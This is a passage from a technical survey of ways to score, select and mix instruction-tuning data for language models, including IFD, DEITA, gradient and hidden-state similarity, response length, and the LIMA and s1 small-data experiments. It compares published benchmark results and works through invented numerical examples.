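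The filter removed a larger share of coding examples than of the dataset as a whole. Chen and colleagues used keywords such as "Java" to find 718 coding examples in Alpaca, and only 85 of them (12 per cent) passed, compared with 18 per cent of all examples. GPT-4 judged AlpaGasus at least as good as Alpaca on 22 of the 29 skills in one test set, but worse on the other seven, including code generation. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker code generation to the loss of coding examples.

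That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The test set has only 218 prompts for all 29 skills, and on HumanEval the filtered model did slightly better than Alpaca (12.2 against 11.7 per cent, a difference of less than one problem). The removal counts are more informative than either result. A single cut-off for the whole pool changes the mix of tasks whenever the grader is stricter about one kind of task, or when the answers to that kind really are worse. As with deduplication, counting examples by category shows this change before any training.

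### Scorers trained on ranked versions

ChatGPT tends to give most examples similar scores when it sees them one at a time. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, avoided this by having ChatGPT compare several versions of the same example. Their method, DEITA, gives each example separate scores for prompt complexity and answer quality.

The complexity scorer is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to predict ChatGPT's scores from the prompt alone. To produce those scores, ChatGPT made each prompt in 2,000 Alpaca examples harder five times, for instance by adding a constraint or another reasoning step, then ranked and scored all six versions together. The quality scorer was built the same way, except that ChatGPT improved the answer five times and the prompt stayed the same.

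The trained scorers can grade a large pool without further calls to ChatGPT. DEITA multiplies the two scores, sorts the pool by the product, and selects examples from the highest score down, skipping any that are too similar to one already selected.

Liu and colleagues also tested single scores by training a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on the top 6,000 examples under each. The better of their two pools had about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, whose prompts ChatGPT had made more complex. The noisier pool had 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and Flan. The results are from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to conversational questions from 1 to 10.

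| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Better pool | Noisier pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest prompts | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's mark for each answer, from 50,000 examples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained quality scorer, from 50,000 examples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained quality scorer, from the whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Trained complexity scorer, from the whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |

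Comparing versions helped. When both methods chose from 50,000 examples, the trained quality scorer did better than ChatGPT's separate marks on both pools. Separate marking, the AlpaGasus approach, did worse than random choice here, although Chen and colleagues had found it better on Alpaca. The full DEITA method, which uses both scores and the check for similar examples, reached 6.46 on the better pool.

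On the noisier pool, however, selecting by quality score (5.67) did little better than selecting the longest answers (5.65). One likely reason is that ChatGPT improved answers partly by adding depth and detail, so the scorer may have learned to score longer answers higher. GPT-4, which judged the trained models, may do the same. A curator should check how closely a quality scorer's scores follow answer length before using it.

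Liu and colleagues measure a conversation's complexity by adding up the scores of its turns, so five simple turns that score 2 each outrank a single difficult prompt that scores 5. It is safer to rank conversations only against others with a similar number of turns.

### Instruction-following difficulty

A judging model gives an example the same mark whichever student will train on it. A score based on the student's own loss can take account of what the student already does well. Raw loss is a poor choice because an answer full of rare names has a high loss whatever the prompt was. *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) therefore compares two losses on the same answer in a measure called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD:

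$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss on the answer, given the prompt}}{\text{loss on the answer alone}}$$

Suppose a model's average loss on an answer is 2.0 per token without the prompt and 1.2 with it. The IFD is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, so the prompt reduces the loss by 40 per cent. A score close to 1 means the prompt barely reduces the loss. The method treats such examples as difficult and therefore worth training on.

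If the loss on the answer rises from 2.0 to 2.2 when the model sees the prompt, the IFD is 1.1. The prompt has made the answer less likely, which often means that the answer belongs to a different question. Examples with an IFD above 1 should be removed before ranking, since they would otherwise rank highest.

Some later work uses perplexities in place of losses. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) divides the perplexity of the answer given the prompt by the perplexity of the answer without it. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, this ratio depends on the difference between the two losses. The loss ratio and the perplexity ratio exceed 1 for the same examples, but they can rank examples below 1 differently, as these invented examples show.

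| Example | Loss without prompt | Loss with prompt | Ratio of losses | Ratio of perplexities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

P is harder by the first measure and Q is harder by the second, so published cut-offs for one version don't apply to the other.

Both versions tend to favour long, open-ended answers. After the first paragraph of a story, a model can predict much of the rest from the story itself, so the original request adds little. Averaging over all tokens can also hide which ones are difficult. *T-SHIRT* (2025) proposes a version that counts only selected tokens, and gives an example that scores high on ordinary IFD but low on the new version.

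An answer can have a high IFD because the task is hard or because the answer is bad, so selecting for high IFD is risky on noisy data. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on the examples with the highest IFD gave an MT-Bench score of 5.91 on the better pool, about the same as random choice, but only 2.46 on the noisier pool, where random choice gave 4.93. Selecting for high perplexity gave lower scores on both pools, 4.06 and 1.89. They found that the high-perplexity examples had very short answers. A one-word answer has no later, easier tokens to bring its average loss down, so an unexpected label can have a higher perplexity than a long answer.

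Results also depend on how IFD is implemented. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared LLaMA 2 7B trained on all of Alpaca with the same model trained on the top tenth, as ranked by each of two versions of IFD. The winning score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of prompts, plus 1, so a score of 1 means a draw with the model trained on all the data. The original version of IFD scored 0.76. Superfiltering, which calculates IFD with a smaller model, scored 1.10 and cut the selection time from 161 minutes to 8.

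### Similarity to a target task

Quality and difficulty scores don't depend on what the model is for. A curator who has a few examples of the target task with good answers can estimate which training examples would help with it. LESS (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) does this with gradients, which describe how the loss changes with each trainable weight.

Training on a candidate example *z* moves the weights θ a small step against its gradient *g*ₓ, written here as *g*(*z*). If the step has size η, the loss on a target example *t* becomes approximately

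$$\ell(t;\ \theta - \eta\, g(z)) \approx \ell(t;\ \theta) - \eta\; g(t) \cdot g(z)$$

The last term is the dot product of the two gradients. Training on the candidate lowers the loss on the target if this term is positive and raises it if the term is negative.

Ranking examples by dot product alone would favour those with large gradients, which short answers tend to have because they contain fewer tokens whose effects can cancel out. LESS therefore uses cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions. Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 0) and two candidates have gradients (3, 4) and (2, 0). The first candidate has the larger dot product (3 versus 2), but the second has the higher cosine similarity (1 versus 0.6) because its gradient points in the same direction as the target's.

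Computing an example's gradient takes about as much work as three forward passes, or runs of the model over a text. LESS does this at several checkpoints of a short LoRA training run, so four checkpoints take the equivalent of about twelve forward passes per example. If the LoRA has 100 million weights, storing full gradients for 300,000 examples at two bytes per number would take 60 terabytes per checkpoint. LESS uses a random projection to compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers, which roughly preserves the similarities between gradients and reduces the storage to about 5 gigabytes per checkpoint.

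RDS+, a later method, compares examples using hidden states, the vectors that a model computes for each token. It averages the final layer's vectors over each example, weighting later tokens more heavily because they reflect more of the text, and ranks candidates by their similarity to the target examples. This needs one forward pass per example and no gradients. With 4,096 numbers per example, the vectors for the same 300,000 examples occupy about 2.5 gigabytes.

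Hidden states measure how similar examples are, which is a less direct guide to usefulness than gradients are. Two solutions to the same arithmetic problem can have nearly identical vectors even though one is wrong, so the curator has to remove wrong answers first. The gradient formula, however, describes only one small training step, and training takes thousands of steps in which examples affect each other.

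Both methods depend heavily on the target examples. If the targets are twenty school algebra problems, the methods will select more school algebra, and the score won't account for whether the model keeps other skills, such as writing a letter. The target examples also shouldn't come from the test used to evaluate the model, because the selection would then fit that test even if no test question entered the training set. For a general assistant, the curator needs target examples for every skill and a separate ranking for each.

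### Length and response ratio

Counting tokens takes almost no compute and is a surprisingly strong baseline for scoring examples. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, found that selecting a fixed number of examples with long responses was a good way to choose training data. Fixing the number of examples favors long responses, which supply more tokens to learn from but also take more compute to train on.

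In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) kept the number of tokens equal and tested four measures: total length; semantic similarity between prompt and answer, which they call alignment; the rarity of the words in the answer; and response ratio, the number of answer tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.

They sorted the examples by each of four measures and divided them into three bins with about the same total number of tokens. They did this for two datasets, Natural Instructions and Flan, and used LoRA to train two base models, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama 3.1 8B, on each bin separately, for a total of 48 training runs.

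Response ratio was the most reliable of the four. Training on its top bin gave clearly lower perplexity on held-out examples than training on its other two bins. When Claude Sonnet 5 rated generated answers from 1 to 10, the top bin was towards the upper end in every combination of model and dataset, but these ratings covered only 100 prompts at a time and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The evidence that the top bin helps models write better answers is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it helps them predict reference answers.

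Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on Flan the middle alignment bin did best. Necula and colleagues noticed that 49 per cent of the examples with high response ratios were in the top alignment bin on Natural Instructions, while on Flan the same share were in the middle bin.

To separate the two measures, they removed the examples with the highest response ratios and sorted the rest by alignment again. The middle bin lost its advantage on Flan with Qwen. When they instead removed the examples with the highest alignment and sorted by response ratio, the results hardly changed. Response ratio apparently explained much of alignment's success, but not the reverse.

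The top bin should do well because its examples devote a larger share of their tokens to the answer, which provides the main training signal. Prompt tokens also counted towards the equal budgets. In Flan's top bin, the median prompt had 44 tokens and the median answer 24.5, so answers made up about 36 per cent of a typical example. In the other two bins, the medians were 113.5 and 3, so answers made up less than 3 per cent. For the same number of tokens processed, the top bin therefore gave the model perhaps a dozen times as many answer tokens to learn from. This matters to anyone paying for compute, but it doesn't show that each answer token was better.

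The study used one random seed and 10 per cent samples of the training data, and it covered only the early part of instruction tuning. Necula and colleagues advise against using response ratio as a universal filter, because it would remove short answers that are correct and useful. The ratio is high for a request to write a positive restaurant review and very low for a request to classify a long review. A strict cut-off would also remove most summaries, since a good summary is much shorter than its source.

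### Usefulness as a demonstration

Showing a model a worked example in its prompt can improve its next answer without any training. Han and Huang use this effect to estimate, with little compute, how useful an example would be for training. An example that helps the model with related tasks when it appears in the prompt may also be worth training on.

For each candidate, they find the 32 most similar prompts, sort them into five clusters, and take the most complex prompt in each cluster according to DEITA's scorer. They then measure how much the IFD of each of these five test prompts falls when the candidate precedes it. The score is

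$$\text{wICI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} \frac{1-\cos(x, x_b)}{2}\,\bigl(\text{IFD}_b^{\text{without}} - \text{IFD}_b^{\text{with}}\bigr)$$

where *x* is the candidate's prompt, *x*_b is a test prompt, and *n* is the number of test prompts. The cosine term gives more weight to help with less similar tasks. Suppose a candidate lowers one prompt's IFD by 0.20 at a cosine similarity of 0.8, and another's by 0.10 at 0.4. The weights are 0.1 and 0.3, so the contributions before averaging are 0.02 and 0.03, and the smaller improvement on the more distant task counts for more.

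With a tenth of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, the new method's winning scores against training on the full dataset were 1.22 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.26 for Mistral 7B. IFD scored 1.20 and 1.25. On WizardLM data, the new method scored higher with Mistral, and IFD scored higher with Llama. These small differences are a weak argument for the new method, which needs eight times as many forward passes.

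Han and Huang say in their abstract that difficulty is negatively correlated with usefulness as a demonstration, but their table shows positive correlations of 0.39 and 0.26. On Alpaca-GPT4, the top tenth of examples under one score shared 10 per cent of its examples with the top tenth under the other, as expected by chance. The two methods therefore selected quite different training examples but produced similar results.

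Jiang and colleagues also use demonstrations, but they score the example that follows the demonstration. They place the most similar example in the dataset before the candidate's prompt and measure how much the loss on the candidate's answer rises. If the loss rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the score is 0.3. They take a high score as a sign that the model is weak at this kind of task, because even a related example did not help. LLaMA 2 7B trained on the top 1 per cent of Alpaca had a winning score of 1.13 against the same model trained on the full dataset.

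This score is probably more vulnerable to defective data. If a question about converting miles has an answer about something else, showing a correct conversion first will make the model more likely to predict a conversion. The loss on the wrong answer will then rise, and the defective example would rank high. Under Han and Huang's score, the same example would probably rank low, because the example would be a poor demonstration for other conversions.

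### Disagreement between sampled answers

Loss-based scores measure how well the model predicts one reference answer, although many prompts have several good ones. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much the model's own answers to a prompt differ from each other, without using the reference answer. They sample five answers to each prompt at a high temperature and use the model's hidden states to turn each answer into a vector of length 1.

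The first part of the score, *D*, measures spread. If μ is the average of the five vectors, *D* = 1 − ‖μ‖², which is zero when all the answers are the same. The second part, *I*, measures whether the answers vary in several directions. It is 1 minus the share of the variation along the direction in which they vary most. The final score is 0.6*D* + 0.4*I*.

Suppose three answers have the vector (1, 0) and two have (0, 1). Their average is (0.6, 0.4), so *D* = 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. All the variation lies along one line, so *I* = 0 and the total is 0.29. If the five vectors were all at right angles, *D* would be 0.8, *I* would be 0.75 and the total would be 0.78. A split between two answers thus scores much lower than five unrelated answers, even though the split may show where the model needs correcting. Real answers also differ in wording, which adds other directions. Li and colleagues found that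 the method did favour mathematics and tasks with a fixed set of choices.

For each of two instruct models, they selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools by taking the highest-scoring examples in each of 1,000 clusters of similar prompts. The method had the best average over six benchmarks for all six combinations of model and pool. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Alpaca-GPT4, it averaged 50.9, compared with 46.1 for random selection and 47.2 for the whole pool.

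The gain depended on the settings. Using only *D* or only *I* gave about 43.8, below random choice. Using 500 or 2,000 clusters instead of 1,000 gave about 46, and a sampling temperature of 2.0 gave 42.9. If Li and colleagues chose the settings by these same benchmark scores, tuning may account for part of the gain on this pool, although they kept the settings fixed for the other pools. Nobody has yet shown that the result holds for a base model, whose five answers may differ only because some of them don't address the question.

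A prompt can also produce varied answers because it is ambiguous or asks for a story. The score doesn't depend on the reference answer, so it is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. The score can help the curator choose prompts, but the curator has to check the answers separately.

### What the scores cost

The figures for IFD, DEITA and usefulness as a demonstration come from Han and Huang, and the others follow from the calculations above.

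| Score | Work for each example |
|---|---|
| Length or response ratio | Counting tokens |
| Similarity of hidden states (RDS+) | 1 forward pass |
| IFD | 2 forward passes |
| DEITA | 2 forward passes, after 36,000 passes to train the scorers |
| Gradients at four checkpoints (LESS) | The equivalent of about 12 forward passes |
| Usefulness as a demonstration | 16 forward passes |
| Answer divergence | 5 sampled answers of up to 180 tokens |
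| Judging model (AlpaGasus) | 1 call to a large model |

By Han and Huang's figures, DEITA needs about 140,000 passes for 52,000 examples, including those for training the scorers, while their own method needs 832,000. So for a large pool, their figures don't support their claim that DEITA needs the most compute of the methods they compared. Liu and colleagues have released DEITA's scorers, so a curator who uses them can skip the training.

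### When three scores disagree

Here are three invented examples. The first asks for a one-sentence summary of a long report, and the response is a correct summary. The second asks for a story, and the response is a decent one. The third asks how to convert miles to kilometres, but the response gives tips for planning a road trip.

| Example | Judge's mark (0–5) | IFD | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
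| Summary | 5.0 | 0.9/3.0 = 0.30 | 25/800 = 0.03 |
| Story | 4.0 | 1.8/2.4 = 0.75 | 600/10 = 60 |
| Miles | 1.0 | 2.4/2.5 = 0.96 | 40/10 = 4 |

The judge ranks the summary first, IFD ranks the mismatched answer about miles first, and response ratio ranks the story first. Averaging the three ranks gives the story 1.67, the miles example 2 and the summary 2.33, so a curator keeping only the top two would still keep the mismatched answer and lose the correct summary.

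The mismatched answer should have been removed before ranking. Its IFD is below 1, so it passes the usual cut-off, but the judge gave it a low mark. Requiring a minimum mark from the judge would work better here than counting that mark as a third of an average. The summary and the story don't need to be ranked against each other. It makes more sense to decide how many summaries and stories the dataset needs, then rank each group separately with a score that suits it. Summaries could be ranked by a judge's mark for accuracy, and stories perhaps by IFD, after removing the bad ones.

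Before applying any score to a whole pool, it helps to read about 50 examples that one score places in the top fifth and another places in the bottom fifth. If most of the examples that IFD ranks high and the judge ranks low have wrong answers, IFD is favouring errors in this pool, and the curator should clean the data before using it. If most are correct but unusual, the judge may be penalising an unfamiliar style, and the curator should lower its minimum mark.

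## Deciding how much to keep and in what proportions

Ranking examples doesn't determine how many to keep. Datasets that work well range from 1,000 examples to more than two million, and the debate over size largely began with one experiment in 2023.

### LIMA and the style hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples.

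| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

LIMA aimed for varied prompts with answers in a uniform style. It took highly rated Stack Exchange questions whose top answer scored at least 10, and dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or referred to other answers. The Reddit stories were picked by hand because the most popular posts there tend to be jokes. The answers written specifically for the dataset kept an even tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

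Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues read 50 answers themselves and found that 44 did what the prompt asked.

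They explain these results with what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small dataset should be enough.

Some of their smaller experiments support this. At first, LIMA had no conversations in its training data, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty conversations can hardly have taught the model to understand dialogue, so it must have had most of that ability already.

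In another test, they trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to sixteen times as much filtered Stack Exchange data, and ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness did not improve. This resembles the plateau in Self-Instruct. But the test shows little about whether more data would improve mathematics, because all the extra examples came from the same source and the ratings were for helpfulness. The main comparison also shows little about mathematics, because crowd workers chose the answer they preferred and nobody scored the 300 answers against a key.

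### Skills that need more data

An evaluator may prefer a model's responses even when many of them are incorrect. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K questions, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses to those of the mathematics-trained model, although the LIMA-trained model gave many wrong answers.

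A larger comparison shows which skills keep improving with more data. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained several models on all 939,000 examples in Tülu 3's mixture and on a random 50,000 of them. AlpacaEval, in the last column, is a chat benchmark in which a model judges the answers.

| Student and data | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) | IFEval (precise instructions) | AlpacaEval |
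|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random 50,000 | 64.8 | 57.3 | 54.7 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all | 76.7 | 62.2 | 67.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, random 50,000 | 83.5 | 68.9 | 72.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, all | 82.9 | 78.7 | 72.5 | 4.6 |

The other 889,000 examples made almost no difference to either model's chat score, as the style hypothesis predicts. But they raised Llama's mathematics score by 12 points and its instruction-following score by 13. Qwen3 improved on neither, probably because its pretraining had already covered similar material, but it gained 10 points in programming. Each result comes from a single run, but gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

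The hypothesis seems roughly right for conversational style but wrong as a general rule. A few examples can bring out a skill the base model already has, but more examples keep helping when the model has only partly learned the skill. How much they help depends on both the skill and the base model.

### Reasoning from 1,000 examples, or from a million

Reasoning data gives the strongest evidence for small datasets outside chat. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model write a reasoning trace for each. They removed failed requests and badly formatted records, leaving 51,581, and then removed questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, leaving 24,496. They selected a final 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring long traces. They trained Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on this selection and on several alternatives.

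| Training set | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 with varied subjects only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| The s1 selection | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the selected examples gave scores close to those from the full set on every test, and took 7 GPU hours instead of 394. The selection's advantage over 1,000 random examples is less certain, because the 13-point gap on AIME amounts to only four of the test's 30 questions.

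The student in this experiment was a large instruct model already trained on a great deal of mathematics. The 1,000 traces probably taught it to work at length before answering, but little new mathematics.

*OpenThoughts* used a smaller student model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and ended with 1.2 million examples. Its researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments, most with about 31,600 examples, to choose a method for each step of building the dataset. For each field, they compared question sources and kept only the best one or two, because more sources lowered the scores. They selected coding questions by a model's rating of their difficulty, and mathematics and science questions by the length of a model's answer. They removed duplicate questions but kept every sampled answer, because filtering out answers that seemed wrong did not clearly improve results.

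The final set has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The trained model scored 53 per cent on AIME 2025 and 54 per cent on GPQA, and scores were still rising as the dataset grew. A thousand good examples may therefore be enough to get a strong model to reason at length, while a weaker one can keep learning from many more. The two projects also used different teacher models, so the student's size may not be the only reason for the difference.

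### Selected, random and full data

Any selection method should beat a random subset of the same size. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested many methods on two pools of about a million examples and found that hardly any clearly did.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found an exception. They rebuilt the collections behind Tülu 3 and its predecessor Tülu 2 without the original cuts, which gave 4.8 million examples for Tülu 3 and 5.8 million for Tülu 2. They first selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, trained Llama 2 7B separately on each selection, and averaged the scores.

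| Method | From 200,000 examples | From 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Similarity of hidden states (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A bigger pool has more examples that closely match a target task, which helps RDS+. It also has more odd examples, which a method that selects for the highest perplexity will pick.

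RDS+ also did well at selecting a single dataset for all seven tests. With 326,000 examples, it averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection, and came within 0.1 of training on the whole pool. On the Tülu 3 pool, with Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples, it averaged 76.1, compared with 74.7 for random selection.

However, RDS+ used between 8 and 500 sample questions from each test as targets, and random selection used none. Ivison and colleagues also tried using general chat prompts from another benchmark, Arena Hard, as the targets. On the Tülu 2 pool the average barely fell, to 50.4, and they conclude that a good set of target prompts generalizes to unseen tasks. But on the Tülu 3 pool the average fell to 67.3, well below random selection, and the score on multilingual questions dropped from 72.1 to 49.4. A curator who uses this method for a general assistant needs target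 examples for every skill that matters.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller budgets, from 500 to 10,000 examples, with three seeds for each. Gradient-based selection (LESS) gave the best results for Llama 2 7B on three of five tasks, and RDS+ was best on school mathematics. Random selection usually did worse at the smallest budgets but caught up as the budget grew, and it matched or beat many of the methods on some tasks. With Olmo 3's Instruct data as the pool, gradient-based selection lost its advantage, and in some settings even the best selection did not improve on the model before fine-tuning.

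They also prove an upper limit on how much the best selection can gain over a random one. The main part of the limit that depends on the number of examples *B* shrinks as

$$B^{-1/d}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the data's representation. With *d* = 8,192, as in their own comparison, going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers this term by only 0.04 per cent, so the formula doesn't explain how quickly random selection caught up. If the data really varied in only ten dimensions, the fall would be 26 per cent. A simpler explanation is that the closest matches go first, and a larger budget has to take poorer ones.

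Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, selected subsets of 70,000 from the two million examples used to train Ant Group's Ling 2.0 models. They trained the 16-billion-parameter Ling-mini-2.0 five times on each subset and on the full set, and averaged the scores on four tests. The full set gave 83.25, a random subset gave 82.58, and the subset chosen by their best method, which compresses the hidden states before comparing them, gave 83.96.

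The apparent win over the full data depends on reporting, for each test, the better result from two settings, compressing to 512 numbers or to 1,024. With 512 throughout, the average is 83.27, practically the same as with all the data. With 1,024 it is 82.97. For a budget of 100,000, neither setting alone beats the full data. The method still beats random selection in three of these four cases, by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

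Shu and colleagues also selected 40,000 examples from Tülu 3's mixture to train Qwen2.5 7B. Taking the longest answers worked best, averaging 73.6, against 69.7 for a variant of their own method and 67.6 for random selection. On the Ling data, with a different student model, taking the longest answers had been by far the worst, at 74.2, so how well a selection rule ranks can depend on the pool and the student.

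### How H-MSAE picked 50,000 examples

H-MSAE needs no target questions. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each example's embedding as a few active features out of thousands. Some features are broad and others narrow, and an example counts towards its narrow features and the broader features that usually occur with them.

The method then adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the one from a small random sample that adds the most coverage. Covering the same feature again adds less each time, because a feature with total coverage *t* gets credit of roughly *t* to the power 0.85. The first unit adds 1 and the tenth adds 0.61. Examples with a high DEITA quality score count for more. The method also sets quotas by length, so a group whose examples are twice as long on average gets twice as many places.

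Half of Cui and colleagues' overall score comes from six tests with definite answers, and the other half comes from three chat tests that a model grades.

| Student | Random 50,000 | H-MSAE 50,000 | All 939,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 43.3 | 46.3 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.5 | 58.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.3 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 53.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1 | 51.3 | 49.9 |

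H-MSAE beat random selection with every student and beat the full dataset with every student except Llama. Most of its advantage was in chat. On the six tests with definite answers, random selection scored slightly higher than H-MSAE with both Llama (64.6 against 63.0) and Mistral (61.1 against 60.7).

Two of the comparisons look unreliable. Mistral scored 35 per cent on ARC, a set of school science questions, after training on all the data, but 76 per cent after training on a random subset. The lower score is more likely to come from wrongly formatted answers than from lost knowledge. If the full-data model had also scored 76, its overall score would have been 53.3, higher than H-MSAE's. Similarly, Qwen3 8B scored 70 on GSM8K after training on a random subset, while the smaller Qwen3 4B scored 83 after the same kind of training, so the largest margin in the table may be partly an accident.

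### Why the verdicts differ

The table gives each selection's advantage in points. The figures for Ling use the published scores, before the correction for settings.

| Study | Pool | Kept | Student | Over random | Over all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | 5.8 million | 326,000 | Llama 2 7B | +3.4 | about 0 |
| Ivison and colleagues | 4.8 million | 939,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.4 | – |
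| Shu and colleagues | 2 million | 70,000 | Ling-mini 16B | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Shu and colleagues | 939,000 | 40,000 | Qwen2.5 7B | +2.1 | – |
| Cui and colleagues | 939,000 | 50,000 | Qwen3 4B | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Cui and colleagues | 939,000 | 50,000 | Llama 3.1 8B | +1.5 | −1.8 |

The results disagree partly because the random subsets came from different pools. Tülu 3's mixture and the Ling data had already been carefully selected, so a random sample of either is a decent dataset. The 5.8-million pool had not, and 71 per cent of it came from one source. Knowing the target also helps, as the poor result with Arena Hard prompts shows.

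Whether a subset can beat the full data depends mostly on what the student model still has to learn. Llama 3.1 8B needed the extra mathematics in the full mixture. If a student already has the skills, a large set of older answers may add little, or may even shift it towards a weaker style. When chat makes up half of the score, a subset can score higher than the full data overall but lower in mathematics.

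### Making a comparison fair

Datasets with the same number of examples can provide different amounts of training. H-MSAE tends to select long examples, so its 50,000 contain more tokens than a random 50,000. Cui and colleagues controlled for this with Qwen3 4B by giving random selection the same length quotas. Over three seeds, random selection averaged 56.6, selection by quality score alone 58.1, and H-MSAE 58.9. An existing quality score therefore accounted for two thirds of H-MSAE's remaining advantage over random selection, and the new method added 0.7 points.

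With three passes over each set, a model trained on all 939,000 examples processes about nineteen times as many examples as one trained on 50,000. If the model trained on the full set does worse, the extra data may be poor, or the training may have gone on too long for the settings used. Researchers should choose the best number of passes separately for each dataset, using questions that are not in the final tests.

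A single run can overstate or understate a method's lead. H-MSAE's lead over MIG, an earlier method based on topic tags, was 0.07 points with Mistral in one run but averaged 0.87 over three. With Qwen3 8B, it was 0.98 in one run and averaged 0.62 over three. A random baseline also needs a new subset for each seed, since one draw may be lucky. Ivison et al. and Nayak et al. both did this.

Judges' preference for long answers can favour one data selection over another. In Ivison and colleagues' 326,000-example comparison, the model trained on data selected with IFD had one of the highest AlpacaEval scores, 57.4, compared with 45.6 for RDS+. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage, it scored 17.0, compared with 89.0 for RDS+. The IFD selection included many ShareGPT conversations, which have long, chatty answers. Answering in that style may have raised the model's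 AlpacaEval score, but it sharply lowered its SQuAD score, which is based on word overlap with a short reference answer.

The same bias may have helped LIMA against Alpaca, since many of LIMA's training answers are hundreds of tokens long. A curator should report average answer length next to every judged score. Some benchmarks also include a length-controlled score, which estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if they were as long as its competitor's. If the advantage disappears in that score, the model has mostly learned from the selected data to write longer answers.

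### Caps and weights

A random sample from a pool has roughly the same proportions as the pool, and these usually reflect how easy each source was to generate. To counter this, the training data for the first FLAN models included at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset. Ivison and colleagues' balanced random selection gives every source an equal quota and redistributes any unused quota among the others. Selecting 326,000 examples from the 5.8-million-example pool this way caps each source at about 45,800. The shares below are calculated from their published counts.

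| Source | Plain random | Balanced random | Tülu 2's own mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Orca (academic tasks answered by OpenAI models) | 70.7% | 14.0% | 9.1% |
| Flan, two sets | 23.4% | 28.1% | 30.3% |
| WizardLM | 2.5% | 14.0% | 9.1% |
| ShareGPT | 1.7% | 14.0% | 34.3% |
| Alpaca with GPT-4's answers | 0.9% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Code Alpaca | 0.3% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Other sources | 0.5% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
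| AlpacaEval | 33.9 | 43.2 | 54.4 |
| Average of seven tests | 44.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 |

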